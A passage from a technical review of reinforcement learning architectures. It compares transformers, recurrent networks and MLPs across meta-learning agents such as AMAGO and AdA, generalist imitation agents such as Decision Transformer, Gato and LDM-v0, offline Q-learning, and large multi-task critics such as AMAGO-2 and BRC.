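Another comparison changed only the sequence network, replacing AMAGO's transformer with a recurrent network that had the same memory size and number of layers. In Dark Key-to-Door, an agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9-by-9 room. It has 500 steps to find both and then use what it has learned as often as possible. The transformer succeeded and the recurrent network made no progress. In Wind, which lasts only 75 steps, the recurrent network seemed slightly more sample-efficient. Recurrent agents had previously solved the key-and-door task with on-policy training, so the failure may come from combining a recurrent network with AMAGO's algorithm.

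### AdA: adaptation at large scale

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) scaled up this approach in an agent called AdA. AdA acts in a simulated 3D world, which it sees through first-person images. It is given a description of the goal, but some or all of the world's rules may be hidden. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come near each other, leaving a purple cube in their place. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent's memory does not. AdA can therefore test combinations of objects in early trials and repeat the useful ones more quickly later. It has a partial task label, since it knows the goal but must discover how to reach it.

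During training, a curriculum selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, which greatly improved its performance on new tasks. Large networks also needed a teacher, a smaller trained agent to imitate. Without a teacher, a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million, but it did clearly better than the smaller network when it also imitated the teacher for the first 4 billion frames.

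AdA scored higher with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. It could not solve a task that required using one object to move another, a situation extremely rare in training. AdA also did better after an expert controlled its body for the first trial, even though its training had included no such demonstrations.

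Bauer and colleagues compared three kinds of memory in networks of the same total size: a recurrent network, the same type of network with attention over 64 stored past states, and a transformer. The plain recurrent network did not adapt. The transformer did best, but adding attention to the recurrent network gave it most of the transformer's advantage. The researchers ran each design only once because they had seen little variation between runs. The designs shared their tasks and training method, so the result is good evidence for attention itself. It also suggests that the main benefit comes from looking up past steps, which does not require a full transformer.

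### Learning to adapt by imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to adapt without using reinforcement learning on the transformer itself. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved everything each agent did, from its first clumsy attempts to its final policy. They then trained a transformer to predict every action from the history before it, by minimising

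−Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

where n indexes the saved histories and hₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ includes the current observation. This is behaviour cloning, except that the demonstrator improves over time and the input covers several episodes. To predict well, the transformer has to anticipate the improvement. On a new task it starts with an empty history, acts, adds the results to its input and continues improving with its weights fixed.

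In the two-goal maze, an ordinary learner might walk to the empty end dozens of times before its weights changed enough to send it the other way. A transformer that imitates records of this learning may learn to switch just as slowly. When Grigsby and colleagues reproduced the method on an 8-by-8 key-and-door room, using 700 source agents that each trained for 50,000 steps, the transformer eventually performed well but took roughly as long as the agents it had imitated. AMAGO, which trains directly for a high return over a limited number of steps, adapted several thousand steps sooner. Imitation is not always this slow, since Laskin and colleagues had reported faster learning than the source algorithm in their own experiments.

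The same model did poorly on bandit problems when trained on expert behaviour alone. A recurrent network trained on learning histories did adapt, though less effectively than the transformer. In this method, training on learning histories seems to matter at least as much as attention.

### Temporal-difference learning inside the network

None of these experiments establishes what calculation the trained layers perform. The layers may carry out temporal-difference learning on the history. *One for All* recounts that Wang and colleagues had shown a transformer with linear attention can do this when values are linear in the state.

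Suppose V(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features and w a list of weights. A past transition j has the error δⱼ = rⱼ + γV(s′ⱼ) − V(sⱼ). One temporal-difference update over the whole history adds α Σⱼ δⱼφ(sⱼ) to w, so the value of the current state s changes by

ΔV(s) = α Σⱼ δⱼ [φ(sⱼ)·φ(s)]

This has the form of attention without the softmax. The current state supplies the query, past states supply the keys, and the errors are the values. A layer can therefore update V(s) without storing w. If it also updates the errors, the next layer can make the next update.

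For example, suppose one past step earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Suppose also that the dot product of the past state's features with themselves is 1, that their dot product with the current state's features is 0.8, and that α is 0.5. All values start at zero, so the error is 1. The first layer raises the past state's value to 0.5 and the current state's to 0.4. The error is now 0.5, so the second layer adds 0.25 to the past state's value and 0.2 to the current state's. With more layers, the values approach 1 and 0.8.

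*One for All* extends the construction to curved value functions by replacing the dot product with exp(sⱼ·s/τ), where τ controls how quickly similarity falls off. Each layer has two attention heads, one to account for the change in value of a transition's first state and one for that of its second. The paper proves that L such layers perform L updates on any trajectory, with the same attention matrices throughout. The values are off by the same constant for every state, which does not affect comparisons between states.

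The experiments install these matrices by hand and keep them fixed. Training adjusts only the scale of each layer's update, which corresponds to the step size α. They used five Meta-World tasks, each with 50 goal positions, and added noise to nearly optimal policies to create different situations to evaluate. After training on the noisiest policies, the temporal-difference error also fell on less noisy ones in all five tasks. Models trained on one task generally transferred among four of the tasks but failed on Button-Press, which needed a very different τ. The tests covered only states early in an episode, because the value functions jump too abruptly elsewhere.

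This confirms that attention can perform the calculation, but nobody trained a generic transformer here, so we don't know whether AMAGO or AdA learns anything similar. The model also only estimates the value of a given policy and doesn't choose actions. In the two-goal maze, it could learn that the left end has little value, but something else would have to send the agent right. A recurrent network could in principle do the same calculation by storing w in its hidden state and updating it after each step.

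### Recurrent networks and MLPs can also use a history

RL² showed in 2016 that a recurrent network can adapt in context without attention. Laskin and colleagues found that RL² with a transformer generally did no better than the original recurrent version on their bandit task, which had 10 options and 100 choices. A bandit history is easy to summarise, because a count of successes and failures for each option contains everything relevant. Attention should help more when the agent must recover one detail from a long and varied history, as in AdA's world or the key-and-door room. Recall tests comparing attention with recurrent networks fit this explanation.

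An MLP can also use a history if designers join the last several steps into one long input. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, gave MLPs a window of examples with their answers, followed by a new question. The MLPs learned to infer the rule from the examples and did about as well as transformers given the same amount of compute, so in-context learning does not always require attention. But those tasks were simple and supervised, and the model did not have to select its own examples.

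The length of the window matters more for an MLP than for a transformer. A Meta-World step contains 45 numbers, made up of 39 readings, 4 action values, a reward and an end flag. Five steps make a manageable 225 inputs. A full episode of 500 steps makes 22,500, and a first layer of 512 units would then need 11.5 million weights. The MLP would also apply different weights to the same event at each position in the window.

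A short history may be enough for Meta-World. Grigsby and colleagues varied AMAGO's history length on single Meta-World tasks with hidden goals. Peak training performance was nearly identical at every length, and success on new goals was slightly lower when the history was long. Their preliminary tests on ML10 and ML45 also suggested that a short history can identify the task, although success there depended heavily on unequal reward scales, a problem that the later AMAGO-2 addresses. An MLP given five steps of history would therefore be a sensible baseline, but the TrMRL and AMAGO comparisons do not include one.

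The nearest substitute is PEARL, which uses an MLP to infer a description of the task from past transitions. In Melo's experiments, it learned the running tasks efficiently but failed at robot manipulation and did poorly at speeds outside the training range. PEARL also uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm from TrMRL, so its results can't settle how the two networks compare.

### What adaptation costs in tasks and steps

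An agent can adapt to a new task in only a few dozen steps, but it needs millions or billions of training steps to learn how. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which presents a faster and simpler set of environments inspired by AdA's, lists the need for thousands of different training tasks as a major limitation of the approach. It puts a single training run of AdA at five weeks.

| System and test | Training tasks | Training steps | Result on new tasks |
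|---|---|---|---|
| RL², small visual mazes | 1,000 mazes | Up to about 250 million | Routes shorten from 52.4 to 39.1 steps |
| TrMRL, target speeds | Speeds drawn from 0 to 3 | 50 million | Best performance after about 20 steps |
| Algorithm Distillation, as reproduced with AMAGO | 700 learning histories | 35 million recorded | Learns about as fast as the source agents |
| ECET, Meta-World ML10 | 10 tasks with varied goals | 50 million | About 35% success |
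| ECET, Meta-World ML45 | 45 tasks with varied goals | 50 million | About 40% success |
| AdA, 3D world with hidden rules | A pool of 25 billion | 100 billion | Improves with more trials on over 80% of tasks |

The RL² figure is correct only if its batch size counts environment steps, as is usual. AdA's total doesn't include its teacher's training. If each AdA step is one decision, 100 billion steps amount to about 420 years of play at normal speed.

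Shala and colleagues developed the agent ECET to reduce the computation needed to process long histories. One transformer summarises a sample of steps from each episode, and a second combines the summaries. With 10 episodes of 50 steps, a single transformer would compute 250,000 attention scores per head and layer, while the two-level design computes about 25,000. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, also cites the heavy computation needed to train AMAGO and AdA as a reason for such hierarchical designs.

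ECET had the highest success rate on the unseen tasks in both ML10 and ML45, ahead of AMAGO, TrMRL and RL², but it still failed in most attempts at them. On its training tasks, it succeeded more than 80% of the time in ML10 and 60% in ML45. Inferring the task is therefore only part of the problem, because an agent may recognise that it has to open a box and still lack the necessary movements.

New versions of a familiar task are much easier. When Shala and colleagues trained agents on a single pushing task with varied goals, both ECET and TrMRL succeeded more than 80% of the time on goals they had not seen. The 1,000 mazes in RL² and the hidden speeds in TrMRL also each vary a single task rather than requiring new skills. Such variations are easy to generate in a simulator, so a requirement for thousands of tasks is far easier to meet if each new goal position counts as a task than if each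 task must be a distinct manipulation skill.

AdA's tasks vary more widely. Bauer and colleagues trained agents on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks, and those with the smaller pool scored lower on new tasks, especially when the network was large. The agents with the larger pool did not need to practise every task in it. Even if every trial had been as short as the rules allowed, 100 billion steps would have covered only about 1.3 billion trials, or one for every 19 tasks.

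## The case for recorded data: transformers trained to imitate across many environments

In the Arnold experiments, imitating specialists raised the score by 51 points, and replacing the MLP with a transformer raised it by 16. Some researchers would expect this pattern in general, because they think an agent becomes broad through supervised learning on recordings from many environments, and that the transformer is just a convenient network. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) introduced Gato, the best-known agent of this kind, in *A Generalist Agent*. They wrote that any general sequence model could do Gato's prediction task, and that they chose a transformer "for simplicity and scalability".

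Supervised training makes it easy to pool environments because the network always predicts the recorded action, whether the recording comes from a video game or a robot arm. Temporal-difference learning, by contrast, has to fit value estimates that may be in the hundreds in one game and below one in another.

### How a Decision Transformer chooses actions

Plain behaviour cloning copies bad play as readily as good play. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, dealt with this by adding to the input how well each recorded episode went. For every step they compute the return-to-go, the undiscounted sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

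R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

A recording then becomes the sequence

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

The network receives the last K steps as 3K tokens. Separate linear layers turn returns, states and actions into tokens, with a convolutional network for images. The three tokens of a step share a learned vector for its position in the episode. A mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so the output at sₜ can depend on R̂ₜ, sₜ and everything earlier, but not on aₜ. Training moves this output towards the recorded aₜ. The network never estimates a value from its own estimates for later steps, which removes one source of instability.

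At run time the future rewards are unknown, so the user supplies a target return. After each action the network takes, the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the next return-to-go is 7.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a search for the shortest path, where each step gives a reward of −1 until the walk reaches the goal. Suppose one recorded walk goes from A through B and C to the goal, for a return of −3, and another goes from A through C to the goal, for −2. Given A and a target of −2, the model should go to C, because only the second walk has that return. The target then becomes −1, which matches the step from C to the goal. They trained the model only on random walks, and it still found the shortest paths when they set the target at each node to the highest return that the model rated as possible.

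On D4RL's walking and running tasks, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. CQL, the strongest temporal-difference method tested, averaged 63.9, and cloning all the data averaged 46.4. The Decision Transformer's advantage over plain cloning may come largely from ignoring bad episodes. Cloning only the best part of the data did about as well on most tasks, although the researchers had to test several cut-offs in the environment to find the right one. On Atari, an MLP trained by cloning did worse than the transformer, but the MLP saw only one step at a time.

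Asking a Decision Transformer for a high return works poorly when no recording shows that return from the current state. Suppose every recording that goes left from a starting point S passes through a junction M and ends with a return of 2, while those that go right end with a return of 5. Another recording starts at M and ends with a return of 10. A Decision Transformer asked for the best return recorded from S goes right. A value-based method can learn that M is worth 10, pass that value back to S and go left. Combining parts of different recordings in this way is called stitching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls difficulty with stitching the "central limitation" of the approach and covers two variants, QDT and Elastic DT, that try to address it.

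### From 41 games to 3,000 environments

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trains a single network on 41 Atari games. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) presents JAT, a smaller, open-source counterpart to Gato. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (Kulak, 2026) presents LDM-v0 and uses the largest collection of environments so far.

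| System | Parameters | Control tasks | Recorded control data | Result on training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato (2022) | 1.18 billion | 596 | 63 million episodes | Above half the expert's score on over 450 tasks |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer (2022) | 200 million | 41 | 4.1 billion steps | 126% of human performance |
| JAT (2024) | Under 200 million | 157 | About 500,000 steps per Atari game; 10,000 or 100,000 episodes per other task | 65.8% of the experts' performance |
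| LDM-v0 (June 2026) | 308 million | About 3,000 | 9.3 billion steps | Matches the specialist on about 1,000 tasks; above 80% of its score on over 1,600 |

The percentages for the Multi-Game Decision Transformer and JAT are averages over the middle half of tasks, which limits the effect of extreme scores. For all the systems, 0% is random or early-training performance.

Lee and colleagues changed the Decision Transformer so that the user doesn't have to know a good score for every game. Their network predicts a probability for each possible return R and then samples one in proportion to

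P(R | history) · exp[κ(R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)]

with κ = 10 and returns between −20 and 100. A return 12 points higher gets 2.7 times the extra weight, so the agent aims for returns that are high but still plausible. It beat a cloning version of the same transformer in 31 of 41 games. Training on all the recordings also worked better than training on the best 10%, so the Decision Transformer got some benefit from poor play.

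Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's return, instead of giving Gato a target return. Gato rounds each number in an observation or action to one of 1,024 values and treats it as a token, as a language model treats a piece of a word. The input starts with an excerpt from a successful demonstration, which identifies the task. About 15% of the training data is text and captioned images.

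Training on many environments may have lowered Gato's performance. It reached the average human score in 23 of 51 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. The cause could be negative transfer, or just that Atari games supplied under a tenth of Gato's training data. A transformer with just 79 million parameters, trained on recordings from specialists in all 50 Meta-World tasks, succeeded at them 96.6% of the time.

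JAT uses two tokens per time step, one for the observation and reward and one for the action. Its average score combines very different results. It reached 99.0% of expert performance on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, and 84.8% on MuJoCo, but only 65.5% on Meta-World and 14.1% on Atari.

LDM-v0 packs each step into one token, so it can take in 2,048 steps of history. It starts with no history or demonstration. Performance improved as the network grew from 32 million to 308 million parameters but seemed to level off at 736 million, although memory limits forced Kulak to train the largest version with smaller batches.

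LDM-v0's count of 3,000 environments probably overstates their variety. Kulak warns that some software libraries contain many closely related tasks. Six of the libraries list between 934 and 955 environments each, which suggests they repackage much the same collection, and together they supply over 1,200 of the training environments. The standard for matching a specialist is also fairly low, because the specialists trained for only 3 million steps, mostly with default settings, while JAT's Atari experts trained for 2 billion. JAT's 14.1% on Atari and LDM-v0's thousand matches are therefore weak evidence of which network is better.

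### The experience behind the recordings

Most of these recordings came from specialists trained by reinforcement learning. For JAT's Atari data, Gallouédec and colleagues trained one agent per game for 2 billion steps, then recorded about 500,000 steps of its play. Over 57 games, that is 114 billion steps of training for 28.5 million recorded steps, a ratio of 4,000 to 1. If the 2 billion are frames and the agents held each action for four of them, the ratio is still 1,000 to 1. Training the specialists for Meta-World and MuJoCo adds to the total. BabyAI's data came from a hand-written program with access to the full state of the grid, so it needed no such training.

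One of Gato's 16 control datasets took even more training to produce. It covers 38 simulated bodies with different sets of limbs. Reed and colleagues trained 30 agents on each body, each with a different random seed and for 140 million steps, or about 160 billion steps in total. The dataset makes up 8% of Gato's training data.

For LDM-v0, Kulak trained three specialists per environment for 3 million steps each and recorded everything they did. The finished policy then labelled every recorded observation with the action it would take. Across 3,000 environments, the specialists took 27 billion steps, of which 9.3 billion passed the quality filters. Preliminary runs to choose algorithms and runs in environments where no specialist improved required additional steps. Producing the data took 12 weeks on four servers, while training the transformer took six days on two.

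The Multi-Game Decision Transformer has the most complete count of training steps, because its 4.1 billion steps are the full training histories of two DQN agents per game and so include the specialists' experience. Lee and colleagues also trained one convolutional network online on many games for about 4 billion steps, a nearly equal amount of data. The online agent's median score was 68% of human performance, while a Decision Transformer with 40 million parameters had a median of 79%, averaged over five runs. Training specialists separately and then training one network on their recorded data therefore worked somewhat better than learning the games jointly, although the agents also differed in network and learning algorithm.

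The specialists' training matters less if they already exist, because a laboratory can record its old agents with little extra effort. But if nobody has solved a task, someone has to train a specialist or write a program that solves it before the generalist can learn by imitation. This kind of generalist can save experience only on new tasks, not on the ones it was trained on.

### Evidence of help on new tasks

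A network could match a thousand specialists by recognising each environment and reproducing the behaviour recorded there, yet be unable to help with a new task. Recognition is often easy; for example, a single frame is enough to identify an Atari game. On ten Meta-World tasks, a version of JAT with no label, demonstration or reward in its input still reached 97.6% of expert performance, though it often failed on the few tasks it could not tell apart. Networks trained on one task each did slightly better, so joint training did not improve performance on these tasks.

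Kulak tested LDM-v0 only on environments from its training set and left open whether the model learned strategies that transfer. Gallouédec and colleagues wrote that they knew of no work demonstrating transfer between domains.

Lee and colleagues did test transfer. They held out five games (Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner) and fine-tuned pretrained networks separately on 1% of the recordings for each game, between half a million and a million steps. The Decision Transformer scored higher than all the other pretrained networks, and larger versions of it transferred better. All the pretrained networks, including a convolutional CQL network, beat a CQL network trained from scratch on the same data, so pretraining helped even without a transformer.

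The 1% sample for each new game also depended on much more play than it contained. It came from the whole history of an agent that had trained on that game for 50 million steps, so it included competent play. An agent that had to collect its own first half-million steps would have much worse data.

Gato could not learn a new task from the prompt alone because its input was too short to hold enough of a demonstration. Reed and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a 364-million-parameter version on up to 1,000 demonstrations of each of four held-out tasks. To see which data helped, they also pretrained other versions, some on data from the task's own domain and others on text and images only.

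| Held-out task | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data best, then same domain; text and images gave no benefit |
| Assembly in Meta-World | All data best by a small margin, then same domain; text and images hurt |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Same domain was enough; text and images also helped |
| Boxing on Atari | No benefit; the untrained network seemed to do best |

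The first two results are modest evidence of transfer between domains, since adding other domains to the pretraining data worked better than pretraining on one domain alone. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing gained nothing because it looks different from the other data. Even pretraining on the other Atari games did not help with Boxing, which is hard to reconcile with the gains on Lee and colleagues' five games. The two studies differ in their networks, training methods and games, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

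Gato's largest gains came on a real robot arm that was already in its pretraining data. That data included about 400,000 episodes of stacking red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 10 episodes with unfamiliar shapes, Gato stacked them as well as the expert that produced the episodes. For the new task of stacking blue on green, Reed and colleagues collected 500 human demonstrations in under three hours. The fine-tuned Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a behavior cloning agent trained from scratch. Gato's fine-tuning also included simulated demonstrations of the new task, which improved its performance. The comparison does not show whether another network with the same pretraining would have done as well.

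### Q-learning on the same kind of data

The results so far suggest that large recordings matter, but not that an agent has to imitate them. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) trained convolutional networks on similar Atari recordings by temporal-difference learning. The method, Scaled Q-learning, builds on CQL, which minimises

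α( E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a_data)] ) + temporal-difference error

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s, and a_data is the recorded action. The first part lowers the values of actions that the recordings do not contain.

Lee and colleagues had found that CQL got no better with larger networks. Kumar and colleagues replaced the IMPALA network common in Atari work with ResNets, a family of deep convolutional networks from image recognition. They also had the network predict a probability distribution over returns instead of a single number, and rescale its internal features to a fixed length. All 40 games share the network except for a separate output layer per game.

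The tests used two sets of recordings from DQN agents. One set contains each agent's full training history, including its best play, and the other contains only the first 20% of that history, when the agents still played badly. Scores are percentages of human performance.

| Recordings | Average score in the recordings | Scaled Q-learning, 80 million parameters | Multi-Game Decision Transformer, 200 million parameters |
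|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, 2 billion steps | 93.5% | 114.1% | 111.8% |
| First 20%, 400 million steps | 51% | 77.8% | 30.6% |

The near-tie on the full history doesn't show which method is better. Lee and colleagues had reported 126% for their model, with 41 games and twice as many steps, and both teams trained their largest networks only once. The difference on the early recordings is too large to dismiss for these reasons. Scaled Q-learning did far better than the play it learned from, and the Decision Transformer did worse, as one would expect if good performance required stitching together parts of mediocre episodes.

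The two agents differ in both network and training method, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of attention. In an earlier, closer test, Lee and colleagues kept the return-conditioned training but replaced the transformer with IMPALA networks of several sizes. The transformer did clearly better, but the IMPALA networks still beat the same architecture trained with CQL, so both the transformer and the supervised training seemed to help. Kumar and colleagues reply that IMPALA was a poor choice, because larger versions got worse under either training method, whereas ResNets improved with size. Lee and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a transformer beats IMPALA, but not that it beats convolutional networks in general.

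Scaled Q-learning also transferred to new games. On the same five held-out games, again with 1% of the data, the pretrained network scored 82% higher on average than other methods, including the Decision Transformer, and 45% higher than an identical network trained from scratch. The 45% figure is better evidence of transfer because only the pretraining differed. Kumar and colleagues kept only the part of the network that processes images and retrained the rest. On altered versions of three training games, the pretrained network learned more from 3 million frames of online play than a single-game DQN agent did from 50 million. But none of the pretrained networks worked well with online learning on Space Invaders, an entirely new game. Kumar and colleagues suspect that learning from recordings had not taught the networks to explore.

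These results support the claim that large and varied recordings produce broad agents, and count against the claim that the agents have to learn by imitation. Imitation is still simpler, because supervised action prediction worked without adjustments like the predicted distribution that Kumar and colleagues used. When they replaced that distribution with an ordinary squared-error loss, the median score of their larger network fell from 98.9% to 59.5%. But imitation needs good recordings, and the survey *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025) criticizes Gato for relying "heavily on dataset optimality".

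These comparisons don't include a transformer trained by temporal-difference learning on the Atari recordings. Kumar and colleagues thought this combination was promising, and a later system, Q-Transformer, uses a transformer to estimate action values.

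## The case for MLPs: large regularised networks shared between tasks

Kumar and colleagues' Atari network did much worse when trained with squared error than when trained to predict a distribution, with the same architecture and data. Researchers who favour MLPs argue that early multi-task MLPs did badly because of training problems like this one and because the networks were too small. If they are right, a large MLP with a suitable loss should be able to share skills between tasks without attention.

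### Why large rewards dominate training

A critic usually learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and their targets. Suppose the correct value is 10 in one task and 1,000 in another, and the critic's estimate is 10% too low in both. The errors are 1 and 100, so the squared errors are 1 and 10,000. If the tasks share a network, training can lower the total loss far more by improving the estimate for the second task. Reducing that task's error from 100 to 99 lowers the loss by 199, while eliminating the first task's error lowers it by 1. A policy trained to maximise the critic's estimates has a similar problem, because a 1% gain in the second task counts as much as doubling the return in the first.

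Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) point out in *AMAGO-2* that the values of different tasks can diverge early in training even when rewards are scaled so that a fully trained agent earns about the same in every task. This happens in Meta-World, where the tasks have similar best returns but an agent learns some of them much sooner than others. PopArt, an older remedy, gives the critic a separate output for each task and normalises each one, which works only if the agent knows which task it is in.

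Many recent agents instead predict probabilities over a fixed set of bins. If bin i stands for the value zᵢ and the critic gives it probability pᵢ, the estimated value is Σ pᵢzᵢ. The target also becomes a set of probabilities yᵢ, and training minimises the cross-entropy

−Σ yᵢ log pᵢ

With bins 0.2 apart, a target of 3.14 can become a probability of 0.3 on the bin at 3.0 and 0.7 on the bin at 3.2. The gradient with respect to the network's raw output for bin i is pᵢ − yᵢ, the predicted probability minus the target probability. This difference always lies between −1 and 1, so a task with huge returns can't produce a huge gradient at the output.

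The bins still have to cover the values from every task. AMAGO-2 compresses the values first, replacing x with sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|). This maps 10 to 2.40 and 11 to 2.48, and it maps 1,000 to 6.91 and 1,100 to 7.00. A 10% error is then about 0.09 on the compressed scale in either task, so it produces a similar loss in both.

### When gradients conflict

Equal reward scales do not prevent tasks from pulling the shared weights in opposite directions. A task's gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights raises its loss fastest, and training moves the other way. Two gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict if their dot product is negative. Take a network with only two weights, where g₁ = (1, 2) and g₂ = (1, −4). The dot product is 1 − 8 = −7. A small step of size η against the average of the gradients changes the first task's loss by

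−η(g₁·g₁ + g₁·g₂)/2 = −η(5 − 7)/2 = +η

and the second task's loss by −η(17 − 7)/2 = −5η. The second task improves and the first gets worse. The first task loses out because its gradient is smaller, so unequal rewards make conflicts more harmful.

When tasks need different actions in the same state, a task embedding lets the network distinguish them, but both tasks still adjust many of the same weights. PCGrad, also called gradient surgery, removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another task's. It requires a task label for each example, and its computation grows with the number of tasks. Defenders of large MLPs think extra capacity can provide much of the same benefit, because a wide network has more room to handle the tasks separately.

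### AMAGO-2: the same transformer with different losses

AMAGO-2 is a transformer agent, but it provides some of the clearest evidence about training losses. Grigsby and colleagues kept the network from the original AMAGO and changed only how it learned. The critic predicted which bin a value fell in, instead of predicting the value as a single number. The actor imitated actions from the agent's own past experience that the critic rated above the current policy's average, instead of maximising the critic's estimate. Each of these actions counted equally, whether it was better than the average by 1 point or by 1,000.

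On the 45 training tasks of Meta-World's ML45, the new losses raised the success rate, the total return and the number of tasks learned. The change to the critic seemed to matter most. After 100 million steps, the agent with both changes, which received no task labels, had more than twice the success rate of the original RL² agent at the same point, and 1.4 times the rate that RL² reached after 400 million steps.

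Two other experiments suggest that reward scale was the cause. On 27 memory tasks whose returns all lie between −1 and 1, the old and new losses performed about equally well, as expected if the new losses mainly correct for scale. Grigsby and colleagues then trained agents on five video games with deliberately unbalanced rewards, multiplying those of the easiest game by 100 and dividing those of another by 10. The agent with the old losses still learned the easiest game but failed to improve in the other four. The agent with the new losses was much less affected.

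Grigsby and colleagues also trained one agent on ten Atari games with unmodified scores, which differ between games by orders of magnitude. The new losses did much better than the old ones in eight games and worse in the other two. They attribute "some, but not all" of the difficulty of multi-task training to unequal returns.

These results show that a poor score from a transformer agent may be weak evidence about transformers in general. The same may be true for MLPs, but these experiments did not compare AMAGO-2 with an MLP, so they do not show whether an MLP would have improved as much.

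### BRC: a much larger critic

The strongest evidence for MLPs comes from BRC, which Nauman, Cygan and colleagues present in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025). BRC combines learned task embeddings with a large regularised critic that predicts values over bins. It learns online from temporal-difference updates, without demonstrations.

When the input is a list of numbers, BRC's actor and critic are both MLPs with residual connections and layer normalisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, which helps stabilise training. The default critic has about 256 million parameters in layers 4,096 units wide, and the largest has about a billion. The actor is 256 units wide. For Atari, a convolutional network processes the image before the fully connected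 layers, so only the results on other benchmarks come from agents built entirely from MLPs.

BRC appends a 32-number task embedding to the state. It also divides each task's rewards by roughly the largest return seen so far in that task, so every task's returns fit the same 101 bins between −10 and 10. In a test on nine humanoid tasks, this normalisation helped somewhat when the critic used squared error, but using the bins balanced the tasks better.

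Nauman and colleagues trained separate agents on different groups of tasks, 283 in total, from five benchmarks. In the largest group, one simulated hand manipulates 85 objects. Other groups include the 50 Meta-World tasks, 20 tasks for a humanoid with hands, 26 Atari games, and a mixed set of 80 tasks with 12 kinds of body.

The researchers tested all eight combinations of BRC's three components (the large critic, task embeddings and bins) on the nine humanoid tasks. Versions without the large critic used one 512 units wide, with about 4 million parameters. Versions without embeddings gave each task its own output layer, and versions without bins trained the critic with a squared error. The researchers measured each component's contribution with Shapley values, which average the gain from adding a component over every order in which the components can be added. The larger critic accounted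 for about 60% of the total improvement, and removing any component lowered the score.

Enlarging an ordinary MLP critic lowered its performance, even when it was trained on several tasks, whereas a regularised critic improved steadily as it grew. When trained on one task at a time, the regularised critic levelled off at about 64 million parameters, but with many tasks it was still improving beyond 250 million. Gradient conflicts also became less frequent as the critic grew, which supports the idea that width can partly replace gradient surgery.

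McLean and colleagues' study of parameter scaling found a similar result on Meta-World. In their widened feed-forward network, enlarging the critic helped more than enlarging the actor. Neither this study nor the BRC ablation included a transformer, so they don't show whether adding parameters would also close any performance gap between MLPs and transformers.

### Joint training compared with specialists

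On HumanoidBench-Hard, the set of 20 tasks for a humanoid with hands, the jointly trained BRC agent matched the best single-task agents with half as many steps per task. For someone who needs only one of the skills, joint training would still take ten times as many steps in total as training a single-task agent.

BRC also needed 40 times fewer gradient updates than the 20 specialists. Most of this reduction comes from how the experiment schedules updates. The joint agent makes two updates each time it takes a step in all 20 tasks, while the specialists make two updates each. This reduces updates by a factor of 20, and the joint agent also needs half as many steps, which brings the factor to 40. Each joint update uses a batch four times as large as usual, so computation falls by less than a factor of 40.

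Joint training raised the average score but lowered scores on some tasks. Liu and colleagues report scores for jointly and separately trained BRC agents after 1 million steps. With hands, joint training raised the standing score from 316 to 840 but lowered the walking score from 771 to 515. Without hands, the running score rose from 439 to 772, while the standing and walking scores barely changed.

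On Atari, joint training raised BRC's mean score from 67% to 85% of human performance, but the jointly trained agent did worse than the single-game specialists in 15 of the 26 games. Most of the rise comes from Boxing, where it scored 45 points and the specialist scored roughly zero. A human scores about 12, so this one game adds more than 14 percentage points to the mean. The Atari results are therefore weak evidence of general transfer.

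Nauman and colleagues suggest that tasks with the same body usually help one another. Combining tasks with different bodies helped in some task sets and made no difference in others. When the tasks did not help one another, BRC still learned, but slightly more slowly.

### BRC on new tasks

A pretrained BRC network also learned new tasks faster than the same type of network starting from random weights. When fine-tuned separately on 15 unfamiliar tasks from Meta-World and HumanoidBench, it reached higher returns over the first 500,000 steps.

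In a second comparison, an untrained network learned from the new task and from all the experience collected during pretraining. The pretrained network still learned faster, so its weights contributed something beyond access to the old data.

Larger networks transferred better, and so did networks pretrained on more tasks. For example, BRC learned running, hurdling and maze navigation better after pretraining on six humanoid tasks than after pretraining on three. All the tasks used the same body, so this experiment does not test transfer to a new robot.

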